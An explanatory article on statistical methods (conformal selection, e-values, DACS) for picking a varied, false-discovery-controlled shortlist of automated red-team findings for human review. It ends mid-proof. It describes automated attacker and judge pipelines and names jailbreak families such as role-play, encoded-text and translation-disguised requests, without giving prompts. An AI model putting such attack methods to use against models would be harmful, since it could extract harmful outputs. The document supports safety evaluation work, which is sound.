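# Choosing a varied set of red-team findings for human review with conformal selection and e-values

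## The review problem and the statistical ideas it needs

Diversity-aware conformal selection (DACS) is a statistical method for picking a varied shortlist from a long list of candidates while limiting the expected share of bad picks. Nair, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying conformal selections*, designed it for problems like drug discovery, where a chemist wants a shortlist of compounds that mostly work and don't all work in the same way. Red teams for language models have a similar problem. Their automated attacks turn up more suspected harmful outputs than people can read. Many are false alarms, and many of the rest can be near-copies of each other. Nobody appears to have published a test of DACS on red-team outputs, so the case for using it depends on whether its assumptions hold there.

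### The red-team pipeline

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe red teaming as using manual or automated methods to probe a language model for harmful outputs, and then updating the model to avoid them. In their own study, at the AI company Anthropic, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks by hand. Each crowdworker wrote their own attacks, read the model's replies and rated how well each attack had gone.

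When that job is automated, an *attacker* model writes prompts for the *target model*, the one under test. A *judge* model then scores how harmful the target's output is. High-scoring outputs are only suspected to be harmful until a human reviewer has read them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that OpenAI built. Its attacker can send a draft attack to a target, read what the target did along with feedback from judge models, edit the draft and try again.

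Automated red-teaming can run at a scale that no human team could match. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many different forbidden requests.

People can label far fewer outputs than automated attacks can produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judge models, uses 6,642 human labels, 2,370 from the researchers and 4,272 through the labelling company Labelbox. That is a large number for the field, but one attack in the audit makes up to 10,000 tries per query, so a single query can produce more outputs than the whole project labelled. The researchers decided that labelling everything would waste their budget on obvious refusals, so they showed people only outputs that a judge had already flagged.

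The judge comes first because scoring by a model is cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, human labels cost about 8 cents each, while a language model labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. Human review of red-team outputs may cost more per item, because the outputs are often much longer than TikTok comments and one reader may not be enough. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, used ten annotators for each item in its validation sample and still needed a rule for five-five splits.

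So it matters a great deal what the reviewers get to read. An unfiltered queue can be mostly false alarms. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) put 1,836 reworded harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases where a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with the rewording. People confirmed 19 of them. In the other 293, either the rewording had lost the harmful intent or the model had not really complied. These rewordings did not even come from an attacker that adapts to the target's answers.

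Repetitive findings also waste a reviewer's time. In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker trained against a single target often settled on a narrow class of attack strategies. A reviewer who has confirmed five variants of one attack learns little from a sixth, even if it is just as harmful.

### The selection task

The *calibration set* consists of $n$ outputs that already have both a judge score and a human label. The *pool* consists of $m$ *candidates*, each a prompt with the target model's output, suspected of being harmful but not yet checked by a person. The judge is a fixed function that takes the text of an output and returns a score, with higher scores for outputs more likely to be harmful.

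In the notation of Nair and colleagues, each item has three parts: $X$, which the judge reads; $Z$, a description used to measure variety; and the label $Y$. Here, a candidate is a *confirmed finding* if reviewers label the output as harmful ($Y > 0$) and a *null* if they don't ($Y \le 0$). $X$ and $Z$ can be the same, or the judge might read the full text while $Z$ records only the kind of prompt behind it. For the pool, $X$ and $Z$ are known but $Y$ is not.

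The task is to choose a subset $\mathcal{R}$ of the pool that scores as high as possible, on average, on some chosen measure of variety $\varphi$, without letting in too many nulls. "Too many" has a precise meaning:

$$\mathrm{FDP} = \frac{\text{number of nulls in } \mathcal{R}}{\max(1, |\mathcal{R}|)}, \qquad \mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FDP}] \le \alpha.$$

The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of nulls in one selected set, and it is defined as zero when the set is empty. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP over repetitions of the whole procedure, with a fresh calibration set and a fresh pool each time. Nair and colleagues interpret the FDR as the average fraction of resources wasted on low-quality picks, which fits this setting well because the resource is reviewers' time.

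In a constructed example, a procedure is run five times. The first run selects 20 candidates, 3 of them null. The second selects 12 with no nulls, the third 20 with 5 nulls, the fourth selects nothing, and the fifth selects 10 with 1 null. The FDPs are 0.15, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0.10, which average 0.10. If those five runs were typical, the procedure would have an FDR of 10%. A team that got the third set would still waste a quarter of its reading, even though the procedure satisfied a 10% bound on the FDR.

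### What a low FDR leaves out

The FDR has a different denominator from the judge's false positive rate, which is the share of harmless outputs that the judge flags. In the results of Moshood and colleagues, the classifiers flagged 312 cases, and 293 of them were false alarms. If we treat the flagged cases as a selected set, its FDP is 293/312, or 94%. If each of the 1,836 prompts got one response from each of the two models, there were 3,672 responses, nearly all of them harmless, and the false positive rate was only about 8%. So a judge that wrongly flags about one harmless output in twelve can still fill a queue almost entirely with false alarms when nearly all outputs are harmless.

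Recall is the share of all harmful outputs in the pool that end up in the selected set, and the FDR does not measure it. Suppose a pool of 1,000 candidates contains 200 harmful outputs, and a method selects 20 candidates, of which 18 are harmful. The FDP is low, at 10%, but recall is only 9%, and 182 harmful outputs stay unread. They might all be variants of the 18 already read, or they might include a kind of failure that nobody has noticed. Low recall is partly intended here, because a method that selects for variety deliberately leaves out real findings that resemble ones already in the set.

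Recall is also hard to measure. Nobody can compute it for the study by Moshood and colleagues, because people checked only the flagged cases. Even perfect recall would cover only the harms in the pool, so none of these measures count harms that the attacker never triggered.

### Exchangeability

We can bound the share of nulls in a set before a person has read it by comparing each candidate with outputs whose labels are known. This comparison is fair only under a condition called exchangeability. *Conformal e-prediction* (Vovk, 2020) gives the usual definition: a finite sequence of random items is exchangeable if its joint distribution does not change when the items are reordered.

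A shuffled deck is the standard example. Suppose we shuffle 100 cards numbered 1 to 100 and deal ten in a row, nine face up and the last face down. The cards are not independent, since a 100 in first place rules out a 100 anywhere else. But every order is equally likely, so the face-down card has exactly a 1 in 10 chance of being the highest of the ten. We can work this out without knowing the numbers on the cards.

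That 1 in 10 is an average over deals. If the nine cards are turned face up and all of them are low, the tenth will probably beat them. The FDR is an average in the same sense, so an unlucky calibration set can make a particular selection worse than the bound suggests.

The argument is also easy to break. If the dealer looks through the rest of the deck and picks a high card for the tenth place, the row looks the same as before, but the 1 in 10 chance no longer holds. In red teaming, the face-up cards correspond to calibration outputs that people have labelled as harmless, and the face-down card to a new candidate that is also harmless. If chance alone decided which of these outputs was the candidate, its judge score is no more likely than any other to be the highest. An attacker that keeps only prompts with high judge scores breaks this condition, just as the dealer did by choosing a high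 card.

### P-values and e-values

A p-value expresses this kind of comparison as a number. It is small when the data would be surprising under the null hypothesis, which here is that the candidate is harmless. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of getting a p-value of $t$ or less is at most $t$. In the ten-card example, if the face-down card has rank $r$ from the top, then $r/10$ is a p-value. DACS starts from conformal p-values, which are ranks of this kind.

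An e-value measures evidence on a different scale. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) defines an e-variable as a non-negative random variable $E$ with $\mathbb{E}[E] \le 1$, and an e-value as its observed value. For example, a ticket that pays 10 if the face-down card is the highest of the ten and nothing otherwise pays 1 on average, so its payout is an e-value.

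Large e-values count against the null because of Markov's inequality. Pick any $C > 0$. Whenever $E$ is at least $C$, it contributes at least $C$ to the average, and the rest of the time it contributes at least zero. So $\mathbb{E}[E] \ge C \cdot \mathbb{P}(E \ge C)$, and since the left side is at most 1 under the null,

$$\mathbb{P}(E \ge C) \le \frac{1}{C}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of getting an e-value of 20 or more is at most 5%.

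Gauthier and colleagues use an e-value that shows where exchangeability comes in. Take $n$ calibration scores and one new score, all positive, and divide the new score by the average of all $n+1$:

$$E = \frac{S_{n+1}}{\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} S_i}.$$

Suppose four harmless outputs have judge scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and a candidate has 0.9. The average of the five scores is 0.3, so the e-value is 0.9/0.3 = 3. The e-value has an expectation of 1 under the null because the same ratios, computed for each of the $n+1$ scores, add up to $n+1$, and they all have the same expectation if the scores are exchangeable. The e-value also cannot exceed $n+1$, so four calibration outputs can never give an e-value above 5, however high the candidate scores. DACS uses a different e-value, built from ranks, with the same upper limit.

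E-values are easier to combine than p-values, which are more familiar and would seem to do the same job. Vovk points out that the average of several e-values is always an e-value, while an average of p-values may need doubling to be valid. Averaging e-values works because expectations add up however the quantities depend on one another. This is useful when all $m$ candidates share one calibration set, which makes their evidence dependent.

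Neither number is the probability that a candidate is harmless. Suppose, in another constructed pool, that 990 of 1,000 candidates are null. A p-value cutoff of 0.05 could let through about 50 nulls and at most 10 real findings, so most of the selected set would be null even though each candidate passed a sensible test. Rules such as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH), which turns a list of p-values into a selected set with bounded FDR, address this problem.

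There is one wrinkle in how DACS uses these ideas. In a textbook test the null is a fixed fact, such as whether a coin is fair. Here chance decides which candidates land in the pool, so whether candidate $i$ is a null is itself random. Nair and colleagues adjust the definition to match, and require

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e_i \cdot \mathbb{1}\{Y_{n+i} \le 0\}\big] \le 1.$$

In words: count the e-value when the candidate is a null, count zero when it isn't, and the average must not exceed 1.

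### What "model-free" means

Nair and colleagues call their FDR control model-free because the bound holds for any judge, however its scores are distributed among harmful or harmless outputs. The bound also holds for finite samples, not just in the limit of large ones. The card argument explains how this is possible, since it relied only on the shuffle and assumed nothing about the numbers on the cards.

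The theorem holds even if the judge assigns random scores. Those scores would carry no information, so strong evidence against any null would be rare. At a strict FDR level, the method would usually select nothing when most candidates are null, and an empty set has an FDP of zero. With a poor judge, the red team therefore gets fewer useful selections, but the FDR bound still holds. The judge does have to be fixed beforehand. If it had trained on the calibration outputs and their labels, its scores on those outputs would look different from its scores on new ones, making the comparison unfair.

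The bound requires exchangeability. Nair and colleagues state their main results for calibration and pool items drawn independently from the same distribution, and note that the method and theory extend to exchangeable data. The condition applies to each item together with its label. However good the judge is, the condition fails if the calibration set comes from last spring's attacks and the pool comes from a new attacker. It also fails if specialists labelled the calibration set under a strict policy and crowdworkers will review the selected candidates under a loose one, because "null" would then have different meanings in the calibration set and the pool.

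## A randomly drawn batch: conformal selection step by step

Exchangeability is easiest to get when the calibration set and the pool come from the same batch. Suppose a red team runs one attacker overnight without changing it, then shuffles the outputs so that chance alone decides which ones get a label. People label the first 99, which form the calibration set, and the next 50 are the pool.

Jin and Candès (2022) introduced conformal selection (CS) for this kind of situation in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, and DACS starts from the set that CS selects. Their FDR bound covers independent draws from one distribution and random draws without replacement from a fixed collection, such as a library of molecules. The red team draws without replacement. The overnight outputs may include many near-copies and so be far from independent, but the shuffle still makes them exchangeable.

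### Why a confidence cutoff fails

Selecting every candidate that the judge is 90% sure about can produce a batch that is mostly wrong, even if the 90% has been checked on labelled data. Jin and Candès show this on test data of 41,127 compounds with known activity against HIV, of which about 3% are active. They used conformal prediction, which gives each compound a set of possible labels that contains the true label 90% of the time, and selected every compound whose set contained only "active". About 80% of the selected compounds were inactive. At 99% confidence, more than 35% were still inactive.

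The 90% figure was accurate only as an average over all compounds. Around 90% of them received a set containing both labels, which always includes the correct one. The method selected the remaining compounds, and it could be wrong about most of them and still be right for 90% of compounds overall.

### From a judge score to a p-value

CS compares each candidate with the calibration nulls instead. It first gives every output a score $V$, where a lower value means stronger evidence of harm. If $\hat\mu(x)$ is the judge's score for an output $x$ with label $y$, the *clipped* score that Jin and Candès recommend is, in the notation of Nair and colleagues,

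$$V(x,y) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } y > 0 \text{ (harmful)} \\ -\hat\mu(x) & \text{if } y \le 0 \text{ (null).} \end{cases}$$

A calibration output that people labelled as harmful gets an infinite score, which takes it out of every comparison. A calibration null gets its judge score with the sign flipped. Nobody knows the candidate's label yet, so CS scores the candidate as if it were a null. The conformal p-value is then

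$$p_i = \frac{1 + c_i}{n+1},$$

where $c_i$ is the number of calibration nulls that the judge scores at least as high as candidate $i$. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the candidate itself, so the p-value is never zero.

If the candidate really is a null, CS guessed its label correctly, and its $V$ is one of $n+1$ exchangeable scores. The card argument then applies, and the chance that the candidate ranks in the lowest fraction $t$ of those scores is at most $t$. This gives

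$$\mathbb{P}(p_i \le t \text{ and candidate } i \text{ is a null}) \le t.$$

A textbook p-value limits the expected share of nulls that get small values. The inequality above limits the expected share of all candidates that are null *and* get small values, so the denominator can be $n+1$ even though the numerator counts only nulls. Suppose 49 of the 99 calibration outputs are null, and 9 of those score at least as high as the candidate. A p-value computed from the nulls alone would be $(1+9)/(49+1) = 0.20$. CS gives $(1+9)/(99+1) = 0.10$, which is half as large because only about half of all outputs are null.

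In *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, Choi (2026) uses *null-reference* for the version that divides by the number of calibration nulls plus one. The clipped version has smaller p-values than the null-reference version, so it selects at least as many candidates. It keeps the same FDR bound as long as nulls are at least as common in the calibration source as in the pool, a condition that a shuffled batch automatically meets.

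### From p-values to a selected set

CS passes the p-values to BH, which sorts them from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$. BH then selects the candidates with the $k$ smallest p-values, or none if no $k$ meets this condition.

The rule is easier to understand after multiplying both sides by $m$:

$$m \cdot \frac{1+c}{n+1} \le \alpha k.$$

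The fraction on the left estimates what share of the source's outputs are nulls that score this high. Multiplying it by $m$ estimates how many such nulls the pool contains. So BH takes the longest list in which the estimated share of nulls is at most $\alpha$.

The constructed queue above has $n = 99$ calibration nulls and $m = 50$ candidates, and we set the FDR level to 0.2. A candidate with $c$ calibration nulls at or above its score has a p-value of $(1+c)/100$, so BH selects it only if the whole selection contains at least $2.5(1+c)$ candidates.

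| Calibration nulls at or above the candidate | P-value | Smallest selection that can include it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 25 |
| 11 | 0.12 | 30 |

Suppose the 27th candidate from the top has nine calibration nulls at or above its score. Its p-value is 0.10 and the threshold for a list of 27 is $0.2 \times 27/50 = 0.108$, so it passes. The 28th candidate has eleven, which gives a p-value of 0.12 against a threshold of 0.112, so it fails. A failure does not end the BH procedure, since the threshold rises with the length of the list. If the 30th candidate also had a p-value of 0.12, BH would select all 30, including the 28th. In this queue no later candidate passes, so CS selects 27. The estimated number of nulls among them is $50 \times 0.10 = 5$, or about 19% of the list.

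Suppose that 20 of the 27 use a role-play prompt, 5 hide the request in encoded text, and 2 disguise it as a translation task. Reviewers will then spend most of their time on the role-play family. CS is designed to select the largest set it can, regardless of attack family. The red team can't safely fix this by deleting role-play candidates until the list looks balanced, because a subset of an FDR-controlled set may have a higher FDR. DACS is designed to prune the set while keeping the FDR controlled.

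### Why the FDR stays below the level

Choi gives a short proof for null-reference p-values. If BH selects $R$ candidates, each null among them adds $1/R$ to the FDP. The pool has at most $m$ nulls, so it is enough to show that each null candidate adds at most $\alpha/m$ on average.

The scores of one null candidate and the $k$ calibration nulls are exchangeable, so the candidate's rank $s$ from the top is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to $k+1$. Without ties, its p-value is $s/(k+1)$. We now hold the $k+1$ scores and all the other candidates fixed, and vary only which of the $k+1$ outputs is the candidate.

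Let $\rho_s$ be the number of candidates that BH would select if we replaced this candidate's p-value with zero. If BH selects the candidate without this replacement, the replacement doesn't change the number selected, so $R = \rho_s$. As $s$ grows, $\rho_s$ stays the same or falls, because when the candidate ranks lower, higher-scoring nulls remain in the calibration set, and those can only raise the other candidates' p-values.

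BH selects the candidate when $s/(k+1) \le \alpha\rho_s/m$. The left side increases with $s$ and the right side doesn't, so the condition holds up to some rank $s^*$ and fails after it. If it never holds, the candidate adds nothing to the FDP. Otherwise BH selects the candidate with probability $s^*/(k+1)$, which is at most $\alpha\rho_{s^*}/m$ because the condition holds at $s^*$. Each time BH selects it, the candidate adds at most $1/\rho_{s^*}$ to the FDP, because $\rho_{s^*}$ is the smallest $\rho_s$ up to that rank. Multiplying the two bounds gives an average contribution of at most $\alpha/m$. Summing over the $m_0$ nulls in the pool gives an FDR of at most $\alpha m_0/m$.

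The clipped version takes one more step. Its p-values are the null-reference ones multiplied by $(K+1)/(n+1)$, where $K$ is the number of calibration nulls. Using them at level $\alpha$ is therefore the same as using null-reference p-values at the higher level $\alpha(n+1)/(K+1)$. If calibration set and pool are independent draws from a source with null proportion $p$, averaging over the labels gives

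$$\mathrm{FDR} \;\le\; p \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\alpha(n+1)}{K+1}\right] = \alpha\left(1-(1-p)^{n+1}\right) \le \alpha.$$

So the share of outputs that aren't nulls offsets the higher level. Jin and Candès prove the bound for draws without replacement by a similar argument about ranks.

The HIV data suggest that the FDR can come very close to the target level. Jin and Candès split the compounds at random 100 times, using 60% to train a small neural network, 20% for calibration and 20% as the pool. At a level of 0.1, the clipped version selected an average of 26.5 compounds from a pool of about 8,200, with an average FDP of 9.6%, and found only 8% of the active ones. At a level of 0.5, it selected 240 and found 41% of the active ones, with an average FDP of 49.5%. Using only the calibration nulls made little difference, with 24.8 selections at the 0.1 level, because 97% of the compounds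 were null. The same restriction reduced power much more on a small recruitment dataset of 215 job applicants.

Power, or average recall, is the expected share of real findings that a method selects. The low power at the 0.1 FDR level is partly due to the predictor. At that level, the selected candidates must have, on average, at least a 90% chance of being real. If even the candidates with the highest judge scores have a lower chance than that, the method will select few.

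### The limit set by few labels

A small calibration set restricts power even when the judge is perfect. With $k$ calibration nulls, the lowest possible null-reference p-value is $1/(k+1)$, for a candidate that beats all of them. BH accepts that p-value only if $1/(k+1) \le \alpha R/m$. As Choi points out, the method must therefore select either nothing or at least

$$L = \left\lceil \frac{m}{\alpha(k+1)} \right\rceil$$

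candidates. For a pool of 2,000, an FDR level of 0.10 and 199 calibration nulls, $L$ is 100.

This is a serious problem if the pool contains fewer than 100 harmful outputs. Suppose it contains 40, and the judge ranks all of them above every null. Any non-empty selection still has at least 60 nulls in it, for an FDP of 60% or more. The FDR bound holds only because such selections are rare. Choi's inequality limits the chance of selecting anything at all to

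$$\frac{\alpha\, m_0/m}{1 - m_1/L} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.98}{1 - 0.4} \approx 16\%,$$

where $m_1$ is the number of harmful outputs in the pool. In at least five runs out of six, on average, the red team would get an empty list from a perfect judge.

For a large pool with null proportion $r$, Choi shows that power can approach one only if

$$k + 1 \ge \frac{1 - \alpha r}{\alpha(1-r)}.$$

If 1% of the pool is harmful and the FDR level is 0.10, the condition requires at least 900 calibration nulls. Meeting it doesn't guarantee high power, since the judge may rank candidates badly. Some power can also remain when the condition is narrowly missed. Choi constructs a case in which 20% of a large pool is harmful and the calibration set has 44 nulls, one too few, but a perfect judge still achieves power of at least 29%.

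The clipped version's smallest possible p-value is slightly lower, at $1/(n+1)$. When 99% of outputs are null, $n$ and $k$ are almost equal, so clipping hardly helps.

The number of labels a red team needs therefore depends on how rare harm is in its pool. In the study by Moshood and colleagues, people confirmed 19 of 312 flagged cases, or about 6%. For a large pool with that share of real findings, a red team would need roughly 150 calibration nulls to meet Choi's condition at the 0.10 level. If the pool were unfiltered and only one output in a thousand were harmful, it would need about 9,000, which is more than the 6,642 human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A red team could filter out low-scoring outputs before it shuffles and labels, as long as it applies the same filter to the calibration set and the pool.

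### Conformal selection on language-model outputs

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) was an early application of CS to language-model outputs. Its aim, opposite to that of red teaming, was to select answers that people could trust, so a "null" was an answer that failed to match a reference. The statistics are the same, but a predictor of correctness replaces the judge.

They had two models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, answer questions from the TriviaQA and CoQA datasets. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer (a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.3). For each question they generated 20 answers and measured how much these agreed. They trained a logistic regression to predict correctness from these measures and the model's own estimate of whether it was right. Each run selected from 500 new questions, and they averaged the results over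 500 runs.

On TriviaQA, the realised FDR stayed at or below the chosen level throughout. Power depended heavily on the model. At a level of 0.05, it reached 0.50 for LLaMA-2 but was close to zero for OPT. Gui and colleagues also tried simply trusting any answer to which the model assigned at least a $1-\alpha$ probability of being right. This pushed the FDR above the chosen level because the models were overconfident, and it also found fewer of the correct answers.

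They conclude that a few hundred labelled examples are enough for fairly high power. They tried 100, 500 and 2,000 examples, using 70% to build the predictor and the remaining 30, 150 and 600 for calibration. More labels helped most at strict levels because of the minimum selection size. With 30 calibration examples, the smallest clipped p-value is 1/31, so at a level of 0.05 the method must select either none of the 500 answers or at least 323.

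A few hundred labels probably won't be as useful to a red team, because harmful outputs may be a small percentage of its pool. Correct answers, the outputs being selected for here, were common. About half of OPT's answers and at least three quarters of LLaMA-2's were correct.

The labels in these experiments also came from automatic comparisons. In a second application, to chest X-ray reports, a report counted as correct if a labelling program found that it agreed with a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. The FDR stayed under control, with lower power than for question answering. But the FDR bound applied to disagreement with the program, and Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the program's scores can differ from those of human evaluators. A red team that wants a bound on what human reviewers will reject therefore has to calibrate on human labels.

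### Choosing the judge with the same labels

A red team often has several judges to choose from, but running CS with each one and keeping the largest selected set is invalid. Bai and Jin (2024), in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, explain why and report that the FDR far exceeded its target level when they did this in their experiments. The judge with the largest set may have been chosen because it happened to give low scores to these particular calibration nulls. In that case, the nulls in the pool tend to look more harmful by comparison, and their p-values come out too small.

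Their method, OptCS, fixes this by choosing a judge separately for each candidate. For candidate $j$, it adds the candidate to the calibration set as a presumed null, recomputes the other candidates' p-values under every judge, and gives candidate $j$ a p-value of zero. It then picks the judge for which BH selects the most candidates. Swapping a null candidate $j$ with any calibration output would not change this choice, so the comparison stays fair. Ordinary BH may not handle the dependence between the resulting p-values, so OptCS also gives each candidate its own threshold and adds a final pruning step. Bai and Jin prove that OptCS keeps the FDR within the target level in finite samples, and show that, under regularity conditions and with enough data, it finds about as many real positives as the judge with the largest CS set.

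OptCS has another version for teams that want to train a judge on all their labels, without holding some back for calibration. It needs $n+m$ training runs when the calibration set contains every label, which would be 149 for the constructed queue. Choosing among three kinds of judge as well would take 447 runs. That is practical for a logistic regression on top of existing judge scores, but not for fine-tuning a large model. Bai and Jin also offer variants that reduce the computation by training each kind of judge only once.

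Like CS, OptCS is designed to select as many candidates as possible, without accounting for variety. Since DACS needs a judge fixed in advance, a red team that plans to use DACS should first compare its judges on a separate set of labels.

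## Diversity-aware conformal selection: the algorithm

The constructed queue shows how much pruning by hand can raise the FDP. Suppose 5 of the 27 candidates that CS selected are nulls, which gives an FDP of 19%. The red team then keeps three of the 20 role-play candidates and all seven from the two small families, encoded text and translation. If the five nulls are all among those seven, the team has removed 17 real findings and no nulls, so the new list has 5 nulls out of 10 and an FDP of 50%.

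This can happen systematically. If the judge makes more mistakes on unusual attacks, small families will tend to contain a higher proportion of nulls, and pruning for variety will favour those families. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) describes a similar pattern in genetics. Researchers test whether a genetic marker is linked to any of thousands of disease codes, which form a tree from broad categories down to specific diagnoses. To avoid repetition, they often keep only the most specific codes that passed the test. Specific codes are more often null than broad ones, so this filter tends to raise the FDP. In a toy example from the paper, the FDP doubles from 1/6 to 1/3.

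Katsevich and colleagues' remedy, Focused BH, requires researchers to choose the filter before they see the data. It estimates the number of nulls before filtering, as BH does, but divides that estimate by the number of candidates left *after* filtering. Suppose the filter for the queue keeps at most four candidates per family. The CS set contains an estimated 5 nulls, and only 10 of its candidates would pass the filter. The estimated share of nulls is therefore 50%, so Focused BH would have to use a stricter p-value threshold. The proof of its FDR bound covers positively dependent p-values and filters that never keep fewer candidates when given more.

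DACS is similarly conservative, since it accounts for the possibility that every estimated null survives the pruning. But it can search all subsets that meet a minimum size and return the most varied one, without needing a fixed filter.

### E-values above a cut

DACS ranks the calibration outputs and the candidates in a single list, with the most suspicious first. It uses the clipped scores from CS, so calibration outputs that people labelled as harmful go to the bottom. A *cut* at position $t$ separates the top $t$ items from the rest. If there are $c_t$ calibration nulls above the cut, the e-value of candidate $i$ is

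$$e_i^{(t)} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n+1}{1+c_t} & \text{if candidate } i \text{ is above the cut} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All candidates above the cut have the same e-value, however far above it they are. In the queue, with $n = 99$, a cut with nine calibration nulls above it gives an e-value of 100/10 = 10. A cut with three gives 25, and a cut with none gives 100.

The ranking can't have ties between judge scores, but a red-team judge that scores harmfulness from 1 to 10 will produce many. Nair and colleagues suggest breaking ties by adding a little random noise to the scores.

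*Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values* (Bashari, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier version of this e-value to average over many data splits, because conformal methods can give different answers depending on how the data are split. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (Lee and Ren, 2024) shows that BH on conformal p-values selects exactly the same set as an e-value version of BH with e-values of this kind, if the cut is the lowest one at which the estimated share of nulls is at most $\alpha$. In the queue, 27 candidates and nine calibration nulls are above this cut.

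### Self-consistency

The e-value version of BH is called e-BH, and it comes from Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. They also studied a larger class of selections. A selected set $\mathcal{R}$ is *self-consistent* if

$$e_i \ge \frac{m}{\alpha|\mathcal{R}|} \quad \text{for every } i \in \mathcal{R}.$$

A small set therefore needs stronger evidence for each of its members than a large one. The e-BH procedure returns the largest self-consistent set, which contains all the others, as *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (2022) points out. DACS searches these sets for the most varied one.

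Any self-consistent set has an FDR of at most $\alpha$, and the proof is short. Each null in the set adds $1/|\mathcal{R}|$ to the FDP. Rearranging the condition above gives $1/|\mathcal{R}| \le \alpha e_i/m$, so

$$\mathrm{FDP} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{\mathbb{1}\{Y_{n+i} \le 0\}}{|\mathcal{R}|} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m e_i\,\mathbb{1}\{Y_{n+i} \le 0\}.$$

Each of the $m$ terms in the last sum has an expected value of at most 1 by the definition of an e-value, so the right-hand side has an expected value of at most $\alpha$.

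The last sum runs over the whole pool, so it doesn't depend on which candidates the team selected. Once the e-values are fixed, the team can choose among the self-consistent sets for any reason, including a reviewer's hunch. The proof also doesn't require the e-values to be independent of each other.

The corresponding rule for p-values gives a weaker guarantee. It would allow any set in which every p-value is at most $\alpha|\mathcal{R}|/m$. Wang and Ramdas cite a 2018 result by Su, which bounds the FDR of such sets by $\alpha(1+\log(1/\alpha))$ under a form of positive dependence. For $\alpha = 0.2$, the bound is 52%.

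By the same proof, if the e-values for nulls average up to $1+\varepsilon$ instead of 1, the FDR bound becomes $\alpha(1+\varepsilon)$. So if a slight failure of exchangeability inflates the e-values by a tenth, the bound rises from 20% to 22%.

### How much each cut lets the team prune

Since all candidates above a cut have the same e-value, we can solve the self-consistency condition for the size of the set. A non-empty set is self-consistent if all its members are above the cut and it has at least

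$$K_t = \left\lceil \frac{m(1+c_t)}{\alpha(n+1)} \right\rceil$$

of them. Without the $\alpha$, the fraction is BH's estimate of the number of nulls above the cut. Even if the pruning removes only real findings and leaves every one of these estimated nulls in, they will make up at most a share $\alpha$ of a set with $K_t$ members.

For the queue, with $m = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the minimum is $2.5(1+c_t)$, rounded up. Suppose that the candidates are ranked as follows:

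| Calibration nulls above the cut | E-value | Estimated nulls | Candidates above the cut (role-play, encoded, translation) | Minimum selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 27 (20, 5, 2) | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 2 | 24 (18, 4, 2) | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 12 (11, 1, 0) | 3 |

At the cut that CS uses, the team can drop only two candidates, so at least 18 of the 25 left will be role-play. Moving the cut up past six calibration nulls removes only three candidates and lowers the minimum list size from 25 to 10. The team can then keep four role-play candidates, four with encoded text and both translation tasks. If the cut moves up until no calibration nulls are above it, the list can be as short as three, but no translation candidates remain.

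A higher cut therefore gives more freedom to prune but leaves fewer candidates to choose from. Raising the cut past a calibration null lowers the minimum by 2.5 on average, while raising it past a candidate removes that option and does not change the minimum.

DACS would not have helped in the unlucky run described earlier, in which five of the seven candidates in the small families were null. Only one of those seven falls below the middle cut, so a list of four, four and two would contain at least four nulls and have an FDP of at least 40%. The estimate of two nulls was too low in that run. Such runs can occur because DACS bounds only the average FDP.

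### Why the team can't just try every cut

Nair and colleagues warn that a red team may lose FDR control if it computes the best list for every cut and keeps the most varied one. If few calibration nulls happen to score highly, the e-values come out too large and the minimum selection size too small. Small minimums make varied lists possible, so a search for the most varied list will tend to pick cuts where the e-values are too large.

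DACS avoids this by revealing the data gradually. The cut starts at the bottom of the list, with all $n+m$ items above it, and moves up one item at a time. Each time it passes an item, DACS reveals whether that item came from the calibration set or the pool. Because $n$ and $m$ are known, DACS can always compute how many calibration outputs remain above the cut, but not which items they are. DACS may also use the descriptions $Z$ of all the items in ranked order. For example, it can use the fact that the third item on the list is an encoded-text attack, even if it has not yet revealed whether that item is a candidate.

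A *stopping time* is a rule for when to stop that uses only what has been revealed so far. For example, "stop at the first cut with three calibration nulls above it" is a stopping time, but "stop at the cut with the most varied candidates above it" is not, because it depends on which of the items above each cut are candidates. The red team's files contain all of this information from the start, so the code has to ignore it for each item until the cut has passed that item.

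Nair and colleagues prove that any stopping time gives valid e-values (their Theorem 2.1). To see why, we can follow a single null candidate as the cut moves up. At the start, all $n$ calibration outputs are above the cut and the candidate's e-value is $(n+1)/(n+1) = 1$. The e-value does not change when the cut passes another candidate.

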